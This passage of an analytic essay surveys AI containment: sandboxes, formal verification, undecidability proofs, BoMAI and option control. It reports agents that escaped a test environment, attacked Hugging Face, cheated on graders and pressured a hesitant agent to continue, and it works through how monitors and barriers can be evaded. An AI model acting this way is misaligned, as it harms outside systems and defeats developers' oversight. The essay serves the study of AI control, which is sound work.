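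However, these authors point out that the known limits don't easily show whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the laws of physics allow minds thousands of times faster than human ones, and that a strong lead in one or two abilities might be enough for a decisive advantage. A general ceiling on intelligence therefore doesn't help much with containment if it is far above human level. A limit helps only when an AI would have to break it to get past a specific barrier.

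People can also be wrong about what the limits are. This is the concern behind Yudkowsky's strong form of cognitive uncontainability, in which an AI uses facts that people do not know. The one-time pad is a good last resort against such an AI, because the proof of its security is pure mathematics. But the key still has to exist somewhere, on paper or in a machine, and any physics the AI has discovered applies to that object.

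### Safeguards that have failed against people

A critic of the RAND report objects that several of its safeguards have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, crossed an air gap. Attackers can defeat encryption and Faraday cages by manipulating the people who have access. If humans can defeat these measures, the critic argues, nobody should expect them to stop a superintelligence by default.

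None of those failures broke a law of physics or mathematics. Stuxnet crossed the air gap because people carried equipment between the two sides. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's claim about the limits therefore survives the critique, but the inference from a limit to a working safeguard is seriously weakened. A laboratory's air gap isn't complete, because staff cross it whenever they bring in software or take out results.

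Vermeer and Heitzenrater do consider that an AI might get around the protocol by persuading people. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and that each attempt risks exposure. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a secret among them. The critic finds this the more promising part of the report but doubts that it can make the AI's chance of success vanishingly small.

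According to the critique, the RAND approach may also be too slow. It requires defenders to reassess their security repeatedly and thoroughly, which could take years, and an AI under development may improve much faster than that.

### Proving that software has no flaw

Most barriers around AI models today are ordinary software. To trust them against any AI, however intelligent, developers would have to show that the software has no flaws. Testing cannot show this because it tries only a sample of possible inputs, but formal verification can rule out at least some kinds of flaw. Someone writes a precise specification of what a program must do or avoid and constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A separate program checks every step of the proof.

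Formal verification is the most direct answer to the premise that developers can block only the escape routes they think of, because a proof covers every input its specification includes, even those nobody thought of.

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart), took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much cheaper way. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. These came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes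 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes how an automatic process turned existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the tested program crash. For a program of 18,000 machine instructions, a proof took about 600,000 lines. Testing could not have covered every input, because the number of possible 64-megabyte inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed.

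The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat better than it is, because the seL4 team proved that their kernel does what its specification says, a much stronger result than proving that a program doesn't crash. Even so, the drop in cost is very large. Defenders also don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a sound checker will reject an invalid one.

### What a proof leaves out

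The guarantees are limited to 239 starting points for tests and to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. Both projects worked on compiled code, the instructions that the machine executes, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into those instructions.

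These barriers still depend on the hardware behaving as modeled. Babcock and colleagues warned that a computation can sometimes cause a hardware fault that corrupts memory, even if the program is correct. They also worried about graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. These had very complex internal software and shared memory with the host machine, without the protections that ordinary processors have.

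Verification also doesn't prevent configuration errors. If an engineer mistakenly adds the wrong server to a list of permitted addresses, a perfectly verified filter will let the traffic through. Proofs about software don't cover what staff copy out of the laboratory either.

The specification may be the most important gap for containment. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but observes that verified systems can still have bugs, and that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A program proved never to crash could still send a file to the wrong place. To verify a sandbox, developers would have to specify containment, including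 every channel through which information must not flow. This is Lampson's problem of listing the channels, although a proof would at least show that the listed channels were closed.

### The case for imperfect containers

In 2016 Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy argued that imperfect containers are worth building. Earlier proposals were so strict that a company facing competition would probably not use them. They therefore sorted containment measures by how much they hinder the AI's development or use. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library, medium containment noticeably slows the AI or its development, and heavy containment severely limits the AI's usefulness. They thought light containment was enough for the research of the time, but probably not for an AI that could improve itself.

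They also wanted work on containers to start early, because software takes years of development and inspection before people trust it with anything critical. Developers who build a container in a hurry have to get it right the first time.

The design by Babcock and colleagues uses several layers, so an AI that breaks through one meets another. Alarms in the outer layers would alert the developers, who could shut the AI down before it got further. Suppose there are five layers, and breaking through each one has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm. The AI then has about a 3% chance of getting through all five unnoticed. If a more capable AI reduces the chance of an alarm to 10% per layer, its chance of success rises to 59%. Layers and alarms therefore help most against an AI that is not far ahead of its guards. For this reason, Babcock and colleagues wanted to keep the AI from inspecting the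 alarms in detail.

No software available in 2016 met all their requirements, which also included trustworthy logs and a way to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. They thought developers could build such a container mostly from existing parts. They also suggested putting a human security researcher in the AI's position to see how far the researcher got. This test would be useful but would measure the container only against human ability.

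### Prisons

An older argument for containment compares it with imprisonment. Prisons often hold inmates who are cleverer than their guards, and most of those inmates do not escape. Intelligence doesn't help much against a thick wall when other people control the doors and the food. The comparison is a fair answer to the view that being outwitted always means losing control.

The comparison with prisons is less reassuring about a much more capable AI. Prison designers know what human bodies can do, and they can learn from centuries of failed and successful escapes. Even the cleverest inmate is human and can't become several times cleverer while serving a sentence. An inmate also has to get past the wall physically, whereas an AI may only need to get information out. And prisons don't depend on their inmates for valuable inventions, as the masters in Vinge's scenario did.

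In some respects, though, an AI is easier to contain than a human prisoner. The people containing it can pause it for as long as they like or return it to an earlier state. If it behaves suspiciously, they can also run the same test again from exactly the same starting point, which Babcock and colleagues wanted every container to allow.

### Ordinary engineering and people with AI tools

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" that people can keep under control without a technical breakthrough. They think power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence, and that people have always gained power through tools. They count AI among those tools, so they think an AI should be compared with people who have AI helping them rather than with people alone.

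On this view, keeping control of an AI looks much more like ordinary safety engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving an AI only the access it needs for its task, monitoring it, and adding circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. They also suggest formal verification and making actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, because reviewers tend to start approving everything without real scrutiny. They admit that their optimism depends partly on AI not becoming superhuman at persuasion.

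These measures are sensible, and an AI with less access has fewer ways out. But the argument about AI-assisted guards is weaker during development than after release. The model in the sandbox is often the most capable one the company has, in which case its guards must either rely on an older, weaker model or use the untested model to help guard itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the risks of AI arise mainly in deployment, so they say less about a model that causes trouble before its release.

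Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not depend on AI staying weak. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect automation to play a gradually larger part in AI development, with no single moment when AI begins to improve itself. Their overall approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, which would still be useful if containment failed.

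## The view that containment is impossible in principle

Formal verification can show that a particular program has a particular property. A general test that could determine, for any program, whether it is safe to run would be far more useful, but mathematicians have known since the 1930s that some general tests of this kind cannot exist. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used that result in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

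Others have stated the conclusion more broadly. The Max Planck Society titled its press release about the work *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The philosopher Sawsan Haider argues that several theorems, including Turing's on halting and Gödel's on incompleteness, together prove that AI cannot be contained. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is correct, but it shows much less than these broader claims.

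### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that counts upward without limit. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, in a finite time, whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. Running the program does not always settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might stop later.

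Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program, G, that takes another program's code and runs the procedure to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. If the procedure outputs "it stops", G runs forever. If it outputs "it runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of whatever the procedure outputs, so the procedure is wrong about G.

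### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a machine with a program *R*. It receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. They divide containment into two functions:

- Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(*R*, *D*) blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE, and allows it if Harm returns FALSE.

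Harm must always reach an answer, and must do so without harming anyone. The proof that it cannot exist works by turning every question about halting into a question about harm:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if that run ends, does something that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm is harmful exactly when *T* stops on *I*, because it never reaches the harmful step otherwise.
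4. Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) would therefore return TRUE exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
5. Anyone who had Harm could solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one operation open to it harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every case.

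A general test for whether programs are safe would have to settle unsolved mathematical problems. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's unproved conjecture says that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

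The corollary relies on an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it when it would do harm *and lets it act otherwise*. Switching a computer off and sealing it in a room prevents harm, but it doesn't meet this definition because it also prevents harmless actions. The researchers recognize that total isolation is an option, but object that it would give up the AI's benefits. Their theorem is about separating harmful runs from harmless ones without error, which is much harder than preventing a system from getting out.

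### One system and every program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research center at Cambridge, replied the same year in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that the theorem rules out a test that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

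Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any computation, but people choose their computations for a reason.

This answer is slightly too simple, because HaltHarm is itself one fixed program, and the undecidability comes entirely from its inputs. The same is true of an AI agent that runs whatever code it receives or writes, and developers now build such agents on purpose. No general method can determine what such an agent would do on every possible input. But developers can restrict the inputs, and they can often establish something about a particular run. CSER also concedes that complex programs may be hard to predict in practice.

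A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases, as Alfonseca and colleagues' own example shows. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, nobody had settled the question even for programs with five internal states. The record holder stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rivals seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and researchers produced a computer-checked proof that the record holder was the winner, though the general problem remains undecidable.

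Real computers also have finite memory, which makes the question decidable but may not make it easier to answer. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. If it runs for more than 2^*m* steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. For 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must take roughly this many steps on some programs. Even with a time limit on the program, an infallible check takes about as long in the worst case as running the program up to that limit.

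### Tests that reject some safe programs

A containment checker can reject some harmless programs by mistake, as long as it never passes a harmful one. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a simple example. No checker can identify exactly the programs that eventually stop, but a checker can accept only those that stop within 100 steps. It will never accept a program that runs forever, though it will wrongly reject one that stops at step 101.

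Pérez-Acle shows that this kind of error is unavoidable. Anyone who watches a program long enough will see any forbidden action it takes, but no amount of watching can prove that it will never take one. A checker that relies on finite evidence and never passes an unsafe program must therefore fail to clear infinitely many safe ones. This may not matter if the checker clears the programs people need. One widely used operating system component, for example, already admits small add-on programs only if it can prove them safe.

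However, cautious rules also reject some safe programs. The simplest such rule refuses any program that contains the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle tested it on models small enough to classify completely, and it accepted 72% of the safe models with three states but only 47% of those with five. A more sophisticated rule would accept more of the safe models.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the theoretical difficulty arises. Of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose behavior was known. But every checker that took less than the full time allowed was wrong about the program designed to defeat it, at all eight time limits in the experiment. An AI trying to get code past a checker is more like the designer of those programs than a random generator, so the results for random programs give developers little reassurance.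 A cautious checker could still reject any program it couldn't show to be safe.

### Barriers that predict nothing

Many barriers do not depend on predicting what a program will do. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, which the computer needs to start. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will obey this rule is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can easily enforce it by watching the program run and stopping it before it writes to one of those cells.

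The same method would contain HaltHarm, the program used in the impossibility proof. A monitor could let it run *T* for a thousand years without determining whether *T* would ever stop, then block the harmful operation if HaltHarm reached it. An air gap needs even less information, because it works the same way whatever the program does next.

A monitor has to recognize the event it is supposed to stop. It can easily recognize a write to a particular memory cell, but harm to humans is hard to recognize, especially if it happens weeks later because somebody acted on a message. There are also rules that no monitor can enforce. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a program must behave exactly as it would if a secret file did not exist. One run cannot show whether the program would have behaved differently without the file. But developers can change the program so that its list of files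 omits the secret one, without needing to know what the program would have done with the information.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents, using Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem extends Turing's result from halting to any property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. According to the paper, this is an obstacle for developers who give an agent an unrestricted programming language and then try to govern it by analyzing its programs, but much less of one if they restrict what those programs can do.

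### Why the proof says nothing about intelligence

The proof doesn't require the machine to be intelligent, only to be able to run any program and do one harmful thing. An ordinary phone meets the first condition. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use phones every day without any proof that an app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, but they doubt that people could be equally confident about a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from the AI's ability to find unexpected routes, which is Yudkowsky's argument, not from the halting problem.

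Greater intelligence would not help the guards with the halting problem either. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that even an extremely advanced machine is a physical device and so, as far as physicists know, cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Neither a guard a million times more intelligent than a human nor the contained AI could build Harm. The theorem therefore cannot show that the difference in intelligence between the guard and the AI matters.

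In a separate argument about intelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to claim that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because no general test can decide which programs are intelligent. If true, this might seem to support the premise that there is no visible sign when an AI becomes dangerous. Fox objects that Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend on a program's answers and not on how it reaches them. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same answers in seconds.

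Fox applies the objection to containment too. A machine could write a secret in its memory, erase it and then give an innocent answer, but anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Fox thinks it is an open question whether containment in this fuller sense is decidable, but suspects it is not. The objection weakens the appeal to Rice's theorem but does not affect the proof about HaltHarm, which doesn't use the theorem.

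### Unpredictable moves and predictable limits

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a different argument, which does depend on relative intelligence. He argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its final goals. His proof applies the reasoning behind Vinge's principle to a superintelligence. Anyone who could predict all its decisions would be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

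This result rules out little beyond perfect prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict the AI's behavior better than chance, and suggests as a rule of thumb that the behavior becomes more surprising as the gap in intelligence grows. The rule works badly in a small domain such as tic-tac-toe. The result also depends on how "superhuman" is defined. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) question that definition and mark the proof as not rigorous.

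For containment, it matters more whether unpredictable actions lead to unpredictable outcomes. In chess they often don't. Bishops move only diagonally, and every diagonal move from a light square ends on another light square. So a spectator who cannot predict any of a chess program's moves can still be certain that its light-squared bishop will never land on a dark square. This holds in every possible game, however strong the player is.

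Developers could know something similar about a sandbox if no command available to the AI opened the network connection. But the rules of chess are complete by definition, whereas a command with a software flaw does something its description leaves out.

Some outcomes may be predictable and still bad, as Deep Blue's wins were for its opponents. If an AI has a motive to escape and its sandbox has a flaw it could easily find, the safest prediction may be that it will get out, even though nobody can say how. Unpredictability means that developers cannot rely on guessing the AI's plan and need limits that cover every plan, but it is not evidence that a container will fail.

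### The wider claim that AI is uncontrollable

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) goes beyond containment and asks whether humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. It distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that exercise would be good for them.

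Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives people both complete control and complete safety. An AI that follows orders literally will follow foolish and malicious ones, while an AI that overrides bad orders takes control away from the person. The other two kinds give up some of each. Containment doesn't address this problem. Even if a sandbox never failed, people would still have to decide what the AI inside should do and which of its results to use, and they could decide badly.

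The formal argument against explicit control is weaker. Yampolskiy imagines giving the AI the order "Disobey!", which it can't obey without disobeying. This shows that no system, including a human clerk or a very simple robot, can carry out every sentence that has the form of an order. The argument has no bearing on containment, because an AI that receives a paradoxical order is still in its sandbox. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists uncontrollability as proved only "under degenerate conditions", and again marks the result as lacking rigor.

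Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. According to one result, the good regulator theorem, the simplest optimal regulator of a system must, roughly speaking, contain a model of that system. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one, which would make relative intelligence decisive. However, as Brcic and Yampolskiy observe, the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. For example, a locked door regulates who enters a room without modeling anyone.

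Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and does not claim that all AI is uncontrollable. He accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He also notes that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof covers only arbitrary programs, but he cites the philosopher David Chalmers's doubts about leakproof systems to support a broader pessimism about confinement.

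Much of the disagreement is about what standard containment has to meet. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero. Yampolskiy considers this insufficient because, where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety." He bases this on how bad a failure would be, without estimating how likely one is. A sandbox with a one-in-a-million chance of failing isn't perfectly safe, but developers have a very good reason to prefer it to one with a one-in-two chance.

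## The view that containment buys time and cannot replace good motives

A middle position between trusting barriers and dismissing them is that a barrier that will eventually fail can still be useful if developers need it only for a while. On this view, a sandbox works as long as the people guarding it are comfortably more intelligent than the model inside. That lead shrinks as the model improves. Once the lead is gone, the model can probably get out, and safety depends on whether it has any reason to. Developers should therefore use the time that containment gives them to make sure the model has no reason to escape.

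### A losing battle

In a September 2026 interview for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She and two other researchers had just spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had left a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cotra argued that developers can strengthen their sandboxes, but the agents will be much more capable in six months. If those agents have the same motives as the ones in July, she said, they will try their hardest to find any remaining holes.

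The argument applies only if the model is looking for holes, which a model with better motives would not do. It also assumes that more capable models help the side trying to get out more than the side keeping them in, which isn't obvious. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

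Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the nonprofit AI Policy Network, takes a similar view. He told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that companies need stronger containment but people should also prepare for a world where "even best practices aren't really good enough." Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a good objection to basing this view on the July incident. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit systems like those in nuclear plants, which often rely on air gaps. The incident is therefore strong evidence about common practice but much weaker evidence about the best practice available. Wildeford is worried about later models, and his concern rests mostly on the general argument about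 relative intelligence.

### Why a model would want to leave

An AI can try to escape containment just to finish a task, without any wish for freedom. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that could work toward one objective for a long time. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox. The new one often kept trying to finish its task, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox to do so.

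The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves without permission. The trouble came mostly from agents that were stuck and had no acceptable way to give up.

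Training may have made this worse. OpenAI found that one training run that contributed to the model had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems, and that these attempts became more common during the run.

Scoring well was a separate motive. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check. The grader OpenAI used made no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage that might expose them. A developer watching only for hostility or a desire to be free would have missed this.

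The same model can also be far more inclined to break out in some circumstances than in others. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. That software may also have limited what the model could do, but a drop this large suggests that inclination matters a great deal.

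Some agents in July refused to take part, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical". Another agent recognized that it should not harm real systems and paused, but went ahead after a different agent set a deadline and told it to proceed.

Good motives therefore have to hold in every copy of a model. If better training cuts each agent's chance of trying to break out from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents tries is still about 63%, assuming they decide independently. Copies of one model probably decide in similar ways, which could make the true figure much lower, but they can also influence one another, as the July agents did. For now, developers need barriers as well as good motives.

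### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Developers could try to build a system that would gain nothing by leaving containment, instead of training a bad motive out of one. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical design for such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) considers an agent that learns to choose whatever actions earn it the most reward. Instead of performing its tasks, a capable enough agent could earn more by taking control of the process that gives out rewards, awarding itself the maximum, and removing anyone who might interfere. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter conclude from this possibility that no designer can close every loophole in how such an agent earns its reward, so they removed the agent's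 reason to look for loopholes outside its containment.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI receives zero for any remaining steps. The argument then has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode.
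2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then it has already received all of that episode's rewards.
4. Nothing it does to the outside world can therefore increase the reward it is pursuing.

If this works, BoMAI's intelligence relative to humans no longer matters in the usual way, because BoMAI would have no reason to take over the world even if it knew exactly how.

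The argument depends on the sealed room. If BoMAI could send a signal out and benefit from the result before the episode ended, the second step would fail and its reason to seek power would return. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed a room to block every known way for information to travel, and put BoMAI on a formally verified operating system with no outside connection. BoMAI's motive is safe only because this barrier works. In the July incident, there was no such barrier. The answers the agents wanted were on the internet, and fetching them could help with the task at hand, so even an agent that cared only about its current task had a reason to leave.

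Even a perfect room isn't enough, because an agent acts on what it believes. The computer stores BoMAI's rewards in its memory. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is stored there, and that it could gain by tricking the operator into having somebody change that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience fits this belief as well as it fits the correct one.

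Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI prefer explanations that need little memory. Each candidate model of the world gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs for predictions within an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than tracking the room alone. Ten extra units of memory would reduce the weight to about a thousandth at β = 0.5 and to a ten-billionth at β = 0.1. They prove that BoMAI will eventually use only models in which it cannot raise its reward through the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

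The proof needs several assumptions:

- One of BoMAI's candidate models must be exactly right. In practice it would have to simulate the entire world, so nobody can build it as described.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world must use more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that successful learning programs used more memory in larger environments. This is only loosely related to the claim.
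- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. The theorem gives no date by which BoMAI will have the right beliefs, and during development an agent is still early in its learning.

BoMAI would also have an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, correct or not. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the errors and try again. This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who argued that an AI acts through whoever carries out its plans. BoMAI would gain nothing by hiding a purpose of its own in a plan, but an operator who trusted a mistaken plan could still do a lot of damage.

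### Leaving an AI no option that would succeed

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyzes how far developers can get by changing what an AI is able to do, which he calls option control, without changing what it wants. His terms roughly follow Bostrom's distinction between capability control and motivation selection. Carlsmith argues that an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best alternative.

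A barrier can help even if it is far from perfect. For example, an AI that values staying at 60, a successful escape at 100 and a failed one at 0 will try to leave only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If better security lowers that chance from 90% to 50%, the AI will stay, even though half of all attempts would still succeed. Without the better security, developers could also keep it in by raising the value it places on staying to more than 90.

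Carlsmith calls this second approach rewarding cooperation. It might mean giving an AI limited resources of its own, or committing to find out later what it wanted and reward it then. He thinks this suits weaker systems best, because an AI powerful enough to take over could take the reward itself. One of the changes OpenAI made after July has a similar effect. Its graders now reward a model for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so an agent that is stuck can earn reward without cheating.

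The most complete form of option control would leave the AI no rogue option with a real chance of success, whatever its motives. Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle is "superhuman strategies". Some are strategies that people could not have thought of in advance, and others are strategies that people could not recognize as dangerous even while the AI was carrying them out. Developers can still stop an AI that they catch using the first kind. The second kind is much worse for containment, because developers could watch the AI escape without realizing it.

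Monitoring also has limits. If reviewers check a random 1% of an AI's actions, an AI that needs five bad actions to escape has about a 95% chance of having none of them checked. If it needs 500, the chance is below 1%, but it might perform all 500 in a few minutes, before anybody can respond. AI reviewers can check every action quickly, but this takes extra computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

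Developers can also test an environment by having a team attack it. Carlsmith suggests that if an escape would take five steps, the team could attempt each one separately, so that succeeding at a step doesn't lead to a real escape. The team has to be about as capable as the AI the developers are worried about, and even then it might miss something the AI would find.

### Whether only a superintelligence could stop one

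Carlsmith expects that people will need superhuman help to close off every option of a full superintelligence. He has also examined a stronger claim, that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent. If this is true, the AIs guarding a superintelligence would be as dangerous as the one they guard. They could cooperate with it, and together they would be able to take over.

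He finds the claim worryingly plausible but not certain. Superhuman help could come from people working with weaker or more specialized AI systems, none of them a superintelligent agent. Proof checkers used in formal verification are a small existing example.

A lot depends on whether developers can trust the helpers. Carlsmith counts a system as trusted if developers can assume that it is not secretly working against them, as they can with a fairly weak model such as GPT-4. A second copy of the sandboxed AI is untrusted. Developers can take some precautions against untrusted guards, such as restricting their communication with the AI they are guarding or slipping in bad outputs to see whether the guards report them. But a superintelligence might find ways to cooperate that nobody had thought to prevent, and Carlsmith calls relying on such guards "an extremely dicey game".

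Cotra and her colleagues have already faced a mild version of this problem. They had six days to study more than 70,000 messages and files from the July incident and needed help from AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that they did not believe that agent had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

Carlsmith concludes that option control is most promising for AIs that are not yet superintelligent. People could contain these systems and use them to work on the harder problem of giving AIs safe motives. He thinks developers will probably have to solve that problem before they build a superintelligence.

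### Slowing down to keep the lead

If containment works only while the overseers are more capable than the AI, developers can also preserve that advantage by slowing the AI's improvement. Both OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2026.

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level OpenAI classes as critical. During the pause, staff strengthened and attacked their research environments and extended their monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while researchers used smaller runs to collect evidence about the model's behavior.

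Despite these improvements, a research model took advantage of a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced on October 23 that training had resumed. This time it had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That is a bigger change than more repairs because it removes a connection that OpenAI would otherwise need to guard.

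Anthropic's delay was different because no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main aims were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

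The AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop, responded that Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Delaying a single training run does not stop progress. If researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, a run postponed from November to January may produce a better model than it would have in November.

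### What a short delay can achieve

One objection to a short delay is that it helps only if the barriers or the AI's motives improve in the meantime. Otherwise the developers put the same model in the same sandbox a few weeks later.

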